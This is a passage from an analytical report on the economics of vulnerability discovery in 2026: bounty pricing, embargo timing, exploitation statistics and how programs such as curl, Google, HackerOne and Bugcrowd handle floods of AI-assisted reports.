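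Searching twice as hard costs four times as much. Each searcher therefore stops where a little more effort would cost more than it adds to the expected prize. Let *x* be an expert researcher's reward, meaning the bounty plus the value of the reputation she gains, divided by her cost of effort. Let *y* be an attacker's illicit gain divided by his cost of effort. With *n* expert researchers, *m* attackers and a probability *K* that the released software still contains a severe flaw, the chance that one of the attackers finds an existing flaw first is

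*m*/(*n* + *m*) × [1 + *nK*(*y* − *x*) / ((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1))]

The first fraction is the attackers' share of the searchers. The bracket adjusts it for how much harder one side searches than the other. A higher bounty raises *x*, so researchers search harder and attackers win fewer races, even though attackers don't search any less in this version of the model.

For example, suppose there are five experts, five attackers and a 50% chance that a severe flaw remains. Both sides have the same cost of effort, and the attackers' prize is three times the researchers' reward, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 9. The table shows how often attackers win as these numbers change.

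| Change | *x* | *y* | Chance that an attacker is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | 58% |
| Researchers' reward doubles | 6 | 9 | 54% |
| Search costs halve for researchers only | 6 | 9 | 54% |
| Search costs halve for both sides | 6 | 18 | 67% |
| Search costs halve for attackers only | 3 | 18 | 71% |

Halving the researchers' costs helps as much as doubling their reward. If everyone's costs halve, the attackers benefit, because their larger prize leads them to increase their effort more. Under Gal-Or and colleagues' formula, an equal fall in costs widens the leading side's advantage, although they describe it as speeding up the race without changing its basic logic.

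That result depends on the model's formula for the chance of winning, which uses the difference between the two sides' efforts. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026), which extends the model to bounty platforms' entry rules, uses the ratio of efforts instead. An equal fall in costs then makes both sides search harder in the same proportion and leaves the odds unchanged. In both versions, a fall in only one side's costs helps that side. If only the attackers' costs fall, Gal-Or and colleagues find that the vendor should raise its bounty for severe flaws, unless the attackers' advantage is so large that the necessary bounty is no longer worth paying.

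In 2026 the cost of searching has probably fallen first for defenders and then for everyone. Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview first, vendors can search private code that outsiders never see, and comparable open-weight models reach attackers about eight months later. A vendor that uses this head start to find and fix flaws leaves fewer for attackers to exploit. One that only collects reports during those months may still have a long list of unfixed flaws when attackers get those models.

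Gal-Or and colleagues also fix the number of people on each side and their motives, so nobody in the model switches from selling to reporting when the bounty rises. This omits the choice in the $3 million example. The assumption that only the first finder gains fits a ransomware gang better than an intelligence agency, because a gang's attacks tend to alert the vendor, while two agencies can quietly use the same flaw for years.

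Cheaper searching can change who looks for flaws. Park and Park compare open systems, which cost nothing to examine, with closed ones, which are costly to examine. They prove that, with enough searchers, attackers are more likely to be first to a flaw in the closed system. Good-faith researchers usually earn less from a discovery, so the cost of looking deters them more. If a flaw is worth $100,000 to a researcher and $1 million to an attacker, and each has a one-in-ten chance of finding it first, the search is worth $10,000 to the researcher and $100,000 to the attacker. Only the attacker will look if searching costs $50,000, but both will if AI cuts the cost to $5,000.

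This suggests that cheaper search could help defenders even when costs fall equally for everyone. This inference extends Park and Park's result, which compares two systems at one time and does not follow one system as it becomes cheaper to examine. Their proof also requires that some good-faith researchers can examine open systems for free. Still, the large number of newly credited finders in 2026 is consistent with lower costs bringing researchers in. No comparable count exists for attackers, so nobody can say which side has gained more people.

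### Quick use, quick reports and stockpiles

The shorter a flaw's life expectancy, the more a researcher loses by waiting to report it. Suppose a flaw's life ends when somebody else reports it. If its life expectancy is 6.9 years, a researcher who waits two weeks loses about half a percent of her expected bounty. If its life expectancy is three months, she loses 14%. At that shorter life expectancy, spending three months turning the flaw into a full exploit chain for a larger reward carries a 63% risk that somebody else will report it first. If she needed only six days, as XBOW did, the risk would be 6%. Fast exploit development therefore helps honest researchers collect the top bounties, as well as making attacks cheaper.

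Attackers have less reason to be discreet when a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for long. A spy who might keep a flaw secret for seven years has good reason to use it only against a few important targets, to avoid drawing attention. If it will probably become known within three months anyway, he loses little future access by using it on thousands of machines at once. Uncertainty about who else knows the flaw has a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal* warns that doubts about exclusivity give buyers an incentive to use purchased exploits imprudently.

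Governments that keep flaws secret face both problems. They justify the secrecy by pointing to competition with China, in which *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) calls zero-days "a strategic resource". The usual objection is that secrecy leaves the public exposed to anyone else who finds the same flaw. An agency that wants to keep 100 working exploits has to replace about 14 a year if they last 6.9 years on average, 100 if they last a year, and 400 if they last three months. As exploits become shorter-lived, the agency gets less from each secret, and the public runs a greater risk that a criminal will find the same flaw.

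A short life could nevertheless lead an agency to hold more exploits at once. If it needs access to a particular phone three months from now and has one exploit with a life expectancy of three months, there is a 37% chance the exploit will still work. With five independent exploits, there is a 90% chance that at least one will. The extra exploits don't help if a new AI model reveals all five in the same week. An agency that can build an exploit within days may prefer to keep the people and models needed to do so, and hold few finished exploits.

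Dan Geer proposed that the US government buy up flaws and disclose them, which would avoid the secrecy. The World Economic Forum (2015) estimated that this would raise spending from about $25 million a year to at least $250 million. Where flaws are plentiful, that spending would barely reduce the number left for attackers. Criminals would also be less likely to find any particular flaw the government keeps secret, unless popular models find it easily. So the case for disclosure is strongest for flaws that an ordinary AI search can find, which also lose their intelligence value soonest.

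### How long an embargo should last

Vendors also keep flaws secret while they prepare a fix. At RAND's old yearly rate of 0.06, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day embargo is 1.5%. At the rough rates of 0.36 to 0.65 implied by the surge in reports of old flaws, the chance is 8% to 15%. To bring it back to 1.5%, the vendor would have to shorten the embargo to 8 to 15 days. These rates count discoveries by anyone, so the chance that an attacker finds the flaw is lower, by an unknown amount.

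Many projects can't produce fixes quickly. Garrity (2026) tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings with a 90-day disclosure deadline in *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* and counted only 27 patches by July 21. Some of the deadlines had not yet passed, but at that pace most of the flaws would still be unpatched when they did. Shortening the deadline would not increase maintainers' capacity to write patches.

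Some open-source developers would drop the secrecy. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer, told the oss-security mailing list that he was tempted to give up on embargoes for flaws found with AI. Alan Coopersmith replied that the maintainers of Linux and of several widely used DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses, seemed to agree. In the same discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) argues that secrecy takes work, which can delay the patch. Meanwhile, another honest researcher may run the same tool and send a duplicate report, or a criminal may run it and start attacking while the maintainers are still keeping the secret. Bachmeyer therefore treats a duplicate as a sign that the flaw may already be "quasi-public", and as a possible reason to end the embargo and fix the flaw faster.

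ROI AI, the firm that disputed how common duplicates were, objected that publishing reports puts maintainers under more time pressure and helps attackers. The objection is fair when users have no fix to install. Bachmeyer's argument is strongest for a flaw that several people have already reported and that the project can fix in a day or two, and much weaker for a flaw with one report and a difficult fix, even if AI found it.

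A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes, because it shows which lines changed and an attacker can work backwards from them to the mistake. Anthropic's test with the public fixes for Firefox flaws showed that AI makes this easier. Google's researchers told The Record (Greig, 2026) that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches, announcements and sample exploits than to search for new zero-days.

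A shorter embargo reduces the risk of attack before the fix becomes public, but not the risk afterward. Users remain exposed until they install the update, and attackers can study the patch in the meantime. In open-source projects, attackers can see the fix even before users can install it, because developers often add it to the public code before releasing a new version. A vendor that can ship updates automatically, as browser makers do, gains a lot from a short embargo. The maker of a device that customers update by hand twice a year gains much less, and may do better to spend the effort on getting patches installed.

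### Attacks in the first half of 2026

If attackers were finding the same flaws as researchers and rushing to use them, more attacks should begin before the flaws became public. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, tested this with VulnCheck's list of flaws known to have been used in attacks. The company added 495 flaws to the list in the first half of the year. For 23.4% of them, the first evidence of an attack dated from the day of publication or earlier, down from 28.9% in 2025. But attacks after publication came sooner, with the median time from publication to the first known attack falling from 120 days to 80. Both changes fit attackers learning about flaws from publication better than attackers discovering them independently.

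In the same report, Garrity found that attackers had used only 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%. Garrity combined flaws credited to Anthropic with those from a Berkeley project that tracks AI discoveries, then checked them against VulnCheck's list. The overall rate was 1.4%, and Garrity concluded that AI-found flaws are no more dangerous than others.

The two percentages measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly added to the list, including those published in earlier periods, divided by the number published in those six months. The 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that attackers had used so far. Garrity also reports that about 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, around 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 that his figures imply were published in the half-year. A like-for-like average is therefore probably between 0.6% and 1.4%, and AI-found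 flaws may attract attackers somewhat more often than the average flaw.

The figure is also uncertain because it rests on only 14 cases, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. CyberScoop pointed out that the main AI bug-hunting programs started only in April and May, so many of the flaws they found had been public for just a few weeks when Garrity counted.

VulnCheck's data can't show what finders choose to do, because the group of 1,061 includes only flaws that somebody has disclosed. It leaves out flaws that finders discover with AI and sell to brokers, as well as those that criminals find with AI and use without anyone noticing. At least one criminal group appears to have tried the latter. In May, Google reported the first zero-day exploit in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the exploit bypassed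 two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a large scale. Google took an invented severity score and textbook formatting in the code as signs of an AI model's work, which would have been harder to recognize if the attacker had tidied the code. Google told the vendor, which patched the flaw.

### Google's figures to August

Google Threat Intelligence Group's September report, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), covers two more months and counts attacks differently. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes its figures. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the year's flaws, but that was 141 flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number that Google itself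 rated "High Risk" rose from 28 to 75.

Google attributes most of the growth to n-days. By its averages, attackers used about 11 zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, while the total rose from about 10.6 flaws a month to 17.6. If those totals include the zero-days, n-days account for only four of the seven additional flaws each month, and zero-days for the other three. The increase in zero-days, more than a third, is also substantial.

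The two companies' figures on zero-days point in different directions. VulnCheck found a smaller share of attacks starting by the day of publication, while Google counted more zero-days a month. Both can be true, since one is a share and the other a count, but the companies also differ greatly in what they observe. VulnCheck listed 495 attacked flaws in six months, and Google listed 141 in eight. Neither series is good evidence of whether secret discoveries by attackers have surged.

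Google's data also suggest why attackers might prefer AI-found flaws. Half of those it identified let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes this to research programs pointing their AI agents at important infrastructure. An AI agent from Hacktron found one such flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within a week. For that flaw, how quickly customers installed the fix mattered more than how likely attackers were to find it independently. Google warns that its count of AI-found flaws is too low, because vulnerability records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix them without publishing a record.

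### Thirty exploits without warning

On June 27, 2026, a researcher using the name "bikini" began publishing exploits for flaws in open-source software, including the Linux kernel, the VLC media player and the file archiver 7-Zip, and had published more than 30 within days. The researcher had automated the search with OpenAI's models and tools. In *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026), the researcher said that none of the maintainers had received advance notice.

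None of the three payoffs explains this choice well. The researcher gave up any bounty or sale, and publishing under a pseudonym limits how much the work can help a career. The researcher's stated motive was to draw people into the field, since exploits that work on current software are more interesting to learn from than write-ups about old versions. Giving flaws away is easier when finding them takes little work. Someone who had spent a year finding 30 flaws by hand would probably think harder about what they could earn.

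The most serious flaw was in libssh2, a library that programs use to make encrypted connections. VulnCheck published it through formal channels and credited another researcher, Tristan Madani, so at least two people had evidently found it. A security analyst told Poireault that attackers were already using it. At that time the developers had added the fix to the public code but had not yet released a version containing it, so attackers had both a published exploit and a patch to study. It is unclear from the account whether the attackers learned of the flaw from bikini's exploit or the patch, or found it themselves.

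The researcher had reported flaws privately before and knowingly chose not to this time. It is unclear whether a bounty would have changed that decision. One release also cannot show whether unannounced publication is becoming more common, because publishing 30 exploits at once attracts more attention than quietly selling one.

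## What bounty programs pay when reports are plentiful

Bug bounty programs post their prices in advance, and in the spring of 2026 they received far more reports than usual. According to Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, HackerOne received 46,947 reports in March, a record and 76% more than a year earlier. About 25% were valid, the same share as before, so the number of valid reports rose from roughly 6,700 to 11,700. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 32% of the valid reports, up from the usual 26% to 28%. In the year covered by HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*, valid reports had grown by only 7%.

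Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. Ross McKerchar, head of security at the software company Sophos, blamed beginners, experienced researchers misled by AI agents, and developers who had built systems that search for flaws and submit reports automatically.

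Both platforms sell help sorting reports, so they gain if customers worry about the volume. But Google saw a similar surge in its own program. By March, Chrome had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026).

These figures include both false reports, which waste the time it takes to check them, and valid reports, which take longer because somebody must also write, review and ship a fix. Rice says that HackerOne's customers were fixing only about 19% more flaws than a year earlier. If they had been keeping up in March 2025, they were now resolving about two-thirds of the valid reports they received, and their backlog grew by about 3,800 in a single month. A better filter would remove false reports but would not reduce this backlog of valid ones. Customers did give priority to critical flaws, with a median time to fix of under 15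 days.

### Programs that stopped paying

Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the curl project, announced in January 2026 that it would stop paying bug bounties, nearly seven years after the payments began. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he called this an attempt "to reduce the terror reporting". Only about 5% of the previous year's reports had been genuine. One report in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), named a function that did not exist and included made-up output from a debugging tool.

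By April, curl was receiving almost no worthless reports. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), 15% to 16% of reports were confirmed vulnerabilities, and many of the others described real bugs. Reports were also arriving twice as fast as in 2025, even though curl no longer paid for them.

The valid share of curl's reports tripled after it ended payments. Ending payments may have driven away people who hoped to earn money from careless reports, but AI models also improved during those months, so curl's experience alone can't separate the two causes. Across HackerOne, where many programs still paid, the valid share stayed flat, which is weak evidence that ending payments helped.

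True reports kept coming, and curl received about ten a day during one week in October, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. He estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours to assess.

Curl responded by asking finders, since October 26, to post low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. It keeps only high and critical ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to use the minor flaws, but he hopes outsiders will help judge reports and check fixes. Researchers with AI tools were already searching each published fix for omissions and similar mistakes, and he would rather they did so before the release.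 Curl can't just dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because a finder can appeal and get a CVE entry from someone else.

Curl also joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic searches open-source projects for flaws, and received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once on November 5. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report suggested a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, and 11 of those problems were still waiting on November 18. The 36 ordinary bugs are hard to class as true or false reports because the mistakes were real but the scanner had overrated them. Stenberg also says that AI tends to find problems that no user has run into.

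The Internet Bug Bounty had a backlog problem even though it did not pay for false reports. It used donations from software companies to pay for flaws found in open-source projects, but only after a project had confirmed, fixed and published the flaw. The finder received 80% of each reward and the project 20%. HackerOne, which runs the program, stopped accepting submissions on March 27, 2026. HackerOne (2026) said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The old split put most of the money into finding flaws, where it was least needed. Maintainers had to assess every report the rewards attracted, but their projects received the 20% only when the flaw was real.

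The pause also affected projects that relied on the donations. Node.js had paid finders through the program since 2016 and had to stop paying them, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node.js still accepts reports.

Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, stopped paying bounties in April because of false reports. Heise's *Due to AI* reports that it still fixes valid flaws and credits their finders. On October 1, Google suspended the bounty for its own open-source projects until 2027, saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated reports were invalid (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). That program had offered up to $31,337 per flaw. False reports were therefore still a problem at Google when they had become rare at curl, as one would expect if money attracts them.

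Curl was still accepting reports without paying bounties in mid-November. Google plans to give an update on its open-source program in the first quarter of 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty set no date for reopening, and Nextcloud hoped to resume payments once it had better filters. It is unclear whether either program had resumed by December.

### What one more report is worth

A vendor may have good reason to pay less for a flaw that is as dangerous as ever. The most a report is worth to it is roughly

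value of a report = harm avoided by an early fix × chance that nobody else would have reported the flaw in time − cost of handling the report

Suppose an early fix avoids $20,000 of harm on average and handling a report costs $500. If an outsider's report is the vendor's only warning 90% of the time, it is worth $17,500 after the handling cost. If the vendor's own AI search or an unpaid volunteer would have found the flaw 95% of the time, the report is worth $500. And if the vendor already knows of more serious flaws than it can fix, handling the report may cost more than it saves.

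Budgets also push prices down. The average bounty on HackerOne was $1,090 in its last annual report. If a company paying that average received 76% more valid reports, it would have to cut its average bounty to about $620 to keep its spending the same.

Duplicates can reduce a finder's earnings even when the posted price doesn't fall. At the duplicate rate Samba's maintainer estimated, a $1,000 bounty is worth an average of about $750 per valid report. Zrahia and co-authors found that when the COVID-19 pandemic brought many new researchers to Bugcrowd, duplicates increased and a valid report became less likely to earn money.

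### Google's new prices

Google's spring 2026 change is the clearest repricing so far because it cut some rewards while raising others. The figures in the table come from SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. The Titan M is a security chip in Google's Pixel phones.

| Target | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, memory error (base rate) | in some cases ten times higher | $500 |
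| Chrome, full exploit chain | up to $250,000 | up to $250,000 |
| Pixel, data taken from the secure chip | up to $250,000 | up to $375,000 |
| Pixel, Titan M attack without a click | up to $500,000 | up to $750,000 |
| The same attack, with lasting access | up to $1 million | up to $1.5 million |

The $500 payment rises if an attacker can easily reach or exploit the flaw. Google also dropped its bonuses for taking over the part of Chrome that displays web pages, a step that AI models could soon perform with little help. On Android, it prioritized kinds of flaws that are hard for automated tools to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*.

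Google says it wanted Chrome reports that add to what its own searches find. In the formula above, this is the chance that nobody else would have reported the flaw. Google's tools can now explain a Chrome bug and suggest a fix, so it asks for a short report with a file that reproduces the problem instead of a long explanation. On Android, however, it pays extra for a proposed fix.

Google's total bounty payments grew despite lower prices for common flaws, reaching a record $17.1 million in 2025. Google expected to pay more in 2026.

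The new prices fit the split that Pesoli and colleagues forecast, and the higher Android rewards fit Vlcek's prediction about top prices. But these prices are weak evidence about what brokers pay, because Google can replace an outsider's report on a minor Chrome flaw with its own search, while a spy agency that needs access to a phone can't use a flaw that Google has found and fixed.

Raising a maximum also costs nothing until somebody earns it. In 2025 Sophos offered up to $80,000 for a flaw in its Windows security product, but Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* shows that the company paid at most $2,000 for one. Across all its products, Sophos paid $59,400 for about 52 reports. Google's $250,000 maximum is more credible because XBOW collected it.

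Google soon reversed part of the cut. In October it quadrupled the base rates for memory errors in Chrome, according to *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026). If the base was still $500, it rose to $2,000. A flaw whose reward had fallen to a tenth of its original amount would then earn 40% of that amount.

Search costs may be one reason. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost an estimated $417 to $833 per finding. At that rate, a $500 reward might not cover a finder's expenses, but $2,000 would. Searching Chrome may cost more or less than searching OpenBSD, however, and costs fell during the year. The reversal also resembles the swings that d'Antoine predicted for the exploit market, but one correction by one company is weak evidence for that prediction.

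GitHub planned to halve payouts from July 27 but keep $30,000 rewards available to some researchers (Antipov, 2026, *Найдёте уязвимость — получите вдвое меньше. GitHub меняет правила игры с 27 июля*). OpenAI, by contrast, raised its top security bounty to $172,000 in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

### Does money still change what people find?

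Google can safely cut its lowest rewards only if the cut doesn't much discourage people who find minor flaws. The best evidence comes from July 2024, when Google raised the maximum reward for the most sensitive targets in its main bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the vulnerabilities that outsiders reported before and after the change. After removing duplicates, they had 957 vulnerabilities from 487 researchers, covering January 2023 to December 2024.

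The elasticity for each kind of flaw is the percentage change in the number of flaws divided by the percentage change in the average reward paid. An elasticity of 1 means doubling the reward doubles the number of flaws. "Exceptional reports" are those that Google's reviewers marked as unusually high quality.

| Kind of flaw | Found per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
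|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, 48.3 | $1,507, $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9, 15.3 | $2,292, $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptional reports | 1.5, 4.7 | $5,064, $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

The estimate for flaws in the most sensitive targets was 7.24, but there were so few of these flaws that the interval ran from 2.2 to 32.4. The published figures imply that outsiders went from finding about one every three months to about three a month.

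Google's monthly spending on these flaws rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, and it received 13 more flaws a month. Each additional flaw was expensive, at about $11,500, because Google also paid more for flaws that people would have reported anyway. The extra spending did improve the mix of flaws. Existing researchers found more of the most valuable ones, and the share in mid-ranking targets fell by half. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive.

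Other causes may account for part of the rise. When Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, the result for flaws in general could easily have been due to chance, but the jump for the most sensitive targets probably wasn't. Google also opened a separate, well-publicized program for its cloud products that October. With cloud flaws excluded, the total no longer rose, but the most valuable kinds still did. There was no significant increase in any kind of flaw at two other Google programs, whose rewards had not changed.

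An earlier study of HackerOne data, *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021), also found that researchers supply only slightly more valid reports when companies pay more.

If people respond to cuts as they did to Google's increase, halving all rewards would reduce the number of flaws reported by 10% to 20%, depending on the method of extrapolation, and the number of exceptional reports by more than half. That supports cutting the base reward while maintaining rewards for exceptional reports. However, the estimates come from a program for websites and cloud services before AI tools became common, and Wang and colleagues offer them as a baseline for later studies.

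After curl stopped paying for reports, it received twice as many, because they had become so much easier to produce. This suggests that people now search popular software for credit, for practice or to test their tools. A small bounty probably adds few real findings to what they would report anyway.

The size of a bounty should still matter for work that remains expensive. XBOW's Chrome chain cost roughly $50,000, so a $25,000 prize would not have covered it. Finders who do this work may even have become more sensitive to price, because a firm with a fleet of AI agents can redirect them within a day if a competitor pays better, while a specialist who has spent years learning one company's products can't easily switch to another's.

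### Paying for fixes instead

If findings are plentiful and fixes are scarce, a sponsor may do more good by paying for fixes. In November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. The shares Lbath and colleagues give for Anthropic's reports imply about 630 fixes, so the ledger may be out of date. Even by that count, about seven in eight flaws had no fix.

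Suppose a sponsor has $100,000 for a project whose volunteers have time to fix 20 flaws. At $1,000 per finding, the money would buy 100 findings, and 80 of them would be added to the backlog. If a fix takes ten hours of skilled work at $100 an hour, the same $100,000 would pay for 100 fixes to flaws the project already knows about.

Some programs are moving toward paying for fixes. When Google suspended its open-source bounty, it pointed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements. HackerOne is reconsidering how the Internet Bug Bounty should reward discovery and repair.

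One objection to paying for fixes is that AI makes them easy to produce too, so programs could end up with too many patches instead of too many reports. Curl has already seen a steep rise in code changes written with AI, and Stenberg suspects that some contributors don't understand what they are submitting. The project now limits each person to two open submissions. A few of the patches that came with Anthropic's 45 reports were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix.

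Patches may also be the wrong thing to pay for. Stenberg says in his slides that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick, and that most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it describes a vulnerability. A sponsor who pays outsiders for patches would then be funding the easier part of the job and giving the maintainers more to review. For Chrome, Google has its own tools for drafting fixes, so it gains little from an outsider's version.

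A fixed payment per fix also rewards the easiest fixes. Someone paid this way would earn more by correcting 36 harmless bugs than by spending a month on one dangerous flaw. Rice recommends changing the underlying design when AI finds the same mistake in dozens of places, but a programmer paid per fix would earn more by patching each place separately. Paying by severity would help, but it would give people a reason to exaggerate severity, and AI-written reports already tend to exaggerate it.

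Vendors also can't stop paying for discovery altogether. In Google's data, finders responded most strongly to money when the flaws were the most valuable, and brokers also offer the most for those flaws. A vendor could stop paying for flaws that its own AI search would find, and divide the savings between fixes and large rewards for the rest.

For open-source projects, a sponsor could pay for maintainers' time rather than each fix. A salaried maintainer earns as much for rejecting a false report as for fixing a real flaw, and has no reason to prefer easy patches. Google and other donors have given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, a project that helps maintainers get the tools and support they need to respond to reports. That is about eight times the $1.5 million that the Internet Bug Bounty had paid researchers since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding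 Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*.

Even a large grant can't immediately supply experienced maintainers. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying in May that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. Anyone hired to relieve him would first have to learn curl's code, probably from him.

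## Screening out worthless reports without losing good researchers

A vendor can also protect its engineers' time by making careless reports more expensive to send, or by rejecting them faster. Someone with an AI agent can produce a report for very little money. If the reward is $500 and the report has a 1% chance of acceptance, sending it is worth $5 on average, and sending a thousand is worth $5,000. The vendor has to check all thousand to find the ten that are real. A senior engineer at the software company Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, according to the company's *Agents vs. agents*. At $150 an hour, checking the thousand reports would cost $75,000 to $150,000.

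Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes making senders share that risk by putting down a deposit of perhaps $100. If the vendor keeps the deposit whenever it rejects a report, the sender can expect to make

chance of acceptance × reward − chance of rejection × deposit

For the report with a 1% chance, any deposit above $5.05 turns the $5 gain into a loss. A report with a 60% chance stays worth sending until the deposit reaches $750. With a $100 deposit, the spammer loses $94 on average, while the sender of the good report earns $260 on average.

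The same deposit would discourage any report with less than a one-in-six chance of earning a $500 reward. Some real programs reward reports at close to that rate on average. Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since the end of 2017, or 19%. At that rate, with a $500 reward and a $100 deposit, the sender would expect to gain $14 per report, before counting her time.

The refund terms therefore matter as much as the amount. Cantina, a bounty platform that specializes in blockchain software, has let programs require deposits since October 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025). Under Cantina's *Deposits for Bounty Submissions*, researchers get the money back if their report is valid or if they made an honest mistake. They lose it for spam, low-effort or AI-generated reports, and for exaggerating a flaw's severity. These terms protect honest researchers only if the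 program can tell who was honest. If it refunded half of the spam it rejected, the deposit needed to deter that spam would double to about $10. Some programs on HackenProof, another platform, are stricter. They charge a fee for each report and refund it only if they pay a bounty or the flaw is a duplicate, so a researcher who makes an honest mistake loses the fee, according to HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements*.

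The same deposit can't suit every reward. A 1% chance at $250,000 is worth $2,500, so a deposit would have to exceed that to deter a gambler, and many good researchers couldn't afford it. Deposits also work best on people who know their reports are weak. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's Daniel Stenberg wrote that many senders of worthless reports seemed to believe they were helping. People who believe that might pay the deposit and stop only after losing it.

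### Demonstrations, track records and bans

A vendor can ask for proof instead of money. Since May 2026, GitHub has required a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it considers a report incomplete if it only says a flaw "could lead to" harm. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub welcomes AI tools as long as the researcher has checked their output. The rule makes reports take more effort, and it also screens out invented flaws because they can't be demonstrated. AI has also made demonstrations of memory errors much cheaper for honest finders.

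Some real flaws are hard to demonstrate without breaking the law. Oyama and colleagues cite the security firm GitGuardian, which reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet. Reviewers wanted proof that the keys could be exploited, which would have required attacking the keys' owners. GitGuardian received no bounty.

Other platforms restrict researchers who haven't proved themselves. Immunefi, which also specializes in blockchain software, limits new researchers to one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment. It bans anyone who opens extra accounts to get around the limit. It also bans people who submit AI-generated reports, because it says ChatGPT can't analyze smart contracts. That reason is out of date, since GPT-5 found two new smart-contract flaws in Anthropic's simulation.

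Code4rena runs contests in which researchers examine blockchain code. Code4rena's *Signal metrics* defines a researcher's score as the share of her medium- and high-risk reports that proved valid. With a score below 0.2, or no score yet, she may send one report per contest, or two if she has verified her identity and supplied tax information. At 0.4 or above she may send ten, or any number if verified. She gets a score only after three medium- or high-risk reports, so an unverified newcomer needs at least three contests to get a score. Code4rena can waive the newcomer's limit for people near the top of rival platforms' rankings.

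Node.js screens researchers by their HackerOne score, which reflects how their earlier reports turned out. HackerOne adds seven reputation points when a report leads to a fix and deducts ten for spam. After more than 30 reports arrived in a month, many of them poor, the project began requiring a minimum score, at first with an exception for newcomers. According to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Node.js ended the exception on February 19 and told newcomers to contact its security team through a chat channel instead.

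Many reports still came in after the score requirement took effect. In *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026), a Node.js developer wrote in August that he was receiving 20 to 40 reports a week, nearly all of them written by AI. Some may have concerned other projects, and there might have been more without the requirement. But Node.js had also stopped paying bounties by then, so even together the two measures had not kept the number of reports low.

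When Bugcrowd investigated its own spam, it found that security firms appeared to be sending thin reports from multiple accounts and using the accept-or-reject decisions to train their AI systems. These firms want the decisions even when they have little hope of a bounty, so cutting the bounty would not deter them, but charging for each decision might.

In March 2026 Bugcrowd began permanently banning accounts that mass-produce reports. Ten invalid reports trigger an identity check, and ten in a row can lead to a 30-day suspension if they came from unchecked automation. Bugcrowd later required identity checks for everyone who submits to its managed bounty programs, but not for its unpaid disclosure programs. Its *Submission Limits for MBB Programs* allows researchers five open reports at a time and exempts those with good records from the limit.

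Scores and caps most affect newcomers, who now receive most of the finder credits in new CVE entries. A vendor that admits only proven researchers may be turning away people who have recently become useful with AI's help.

### What happens when researchers leave

Oyama and colleagues ask whether entry rules benefit the vendors they are supposed to protect. They extend Gal-Or and colleagues' model of a race between researchers and attackers by adding costs for complying with the platform's rules and for handling reports.

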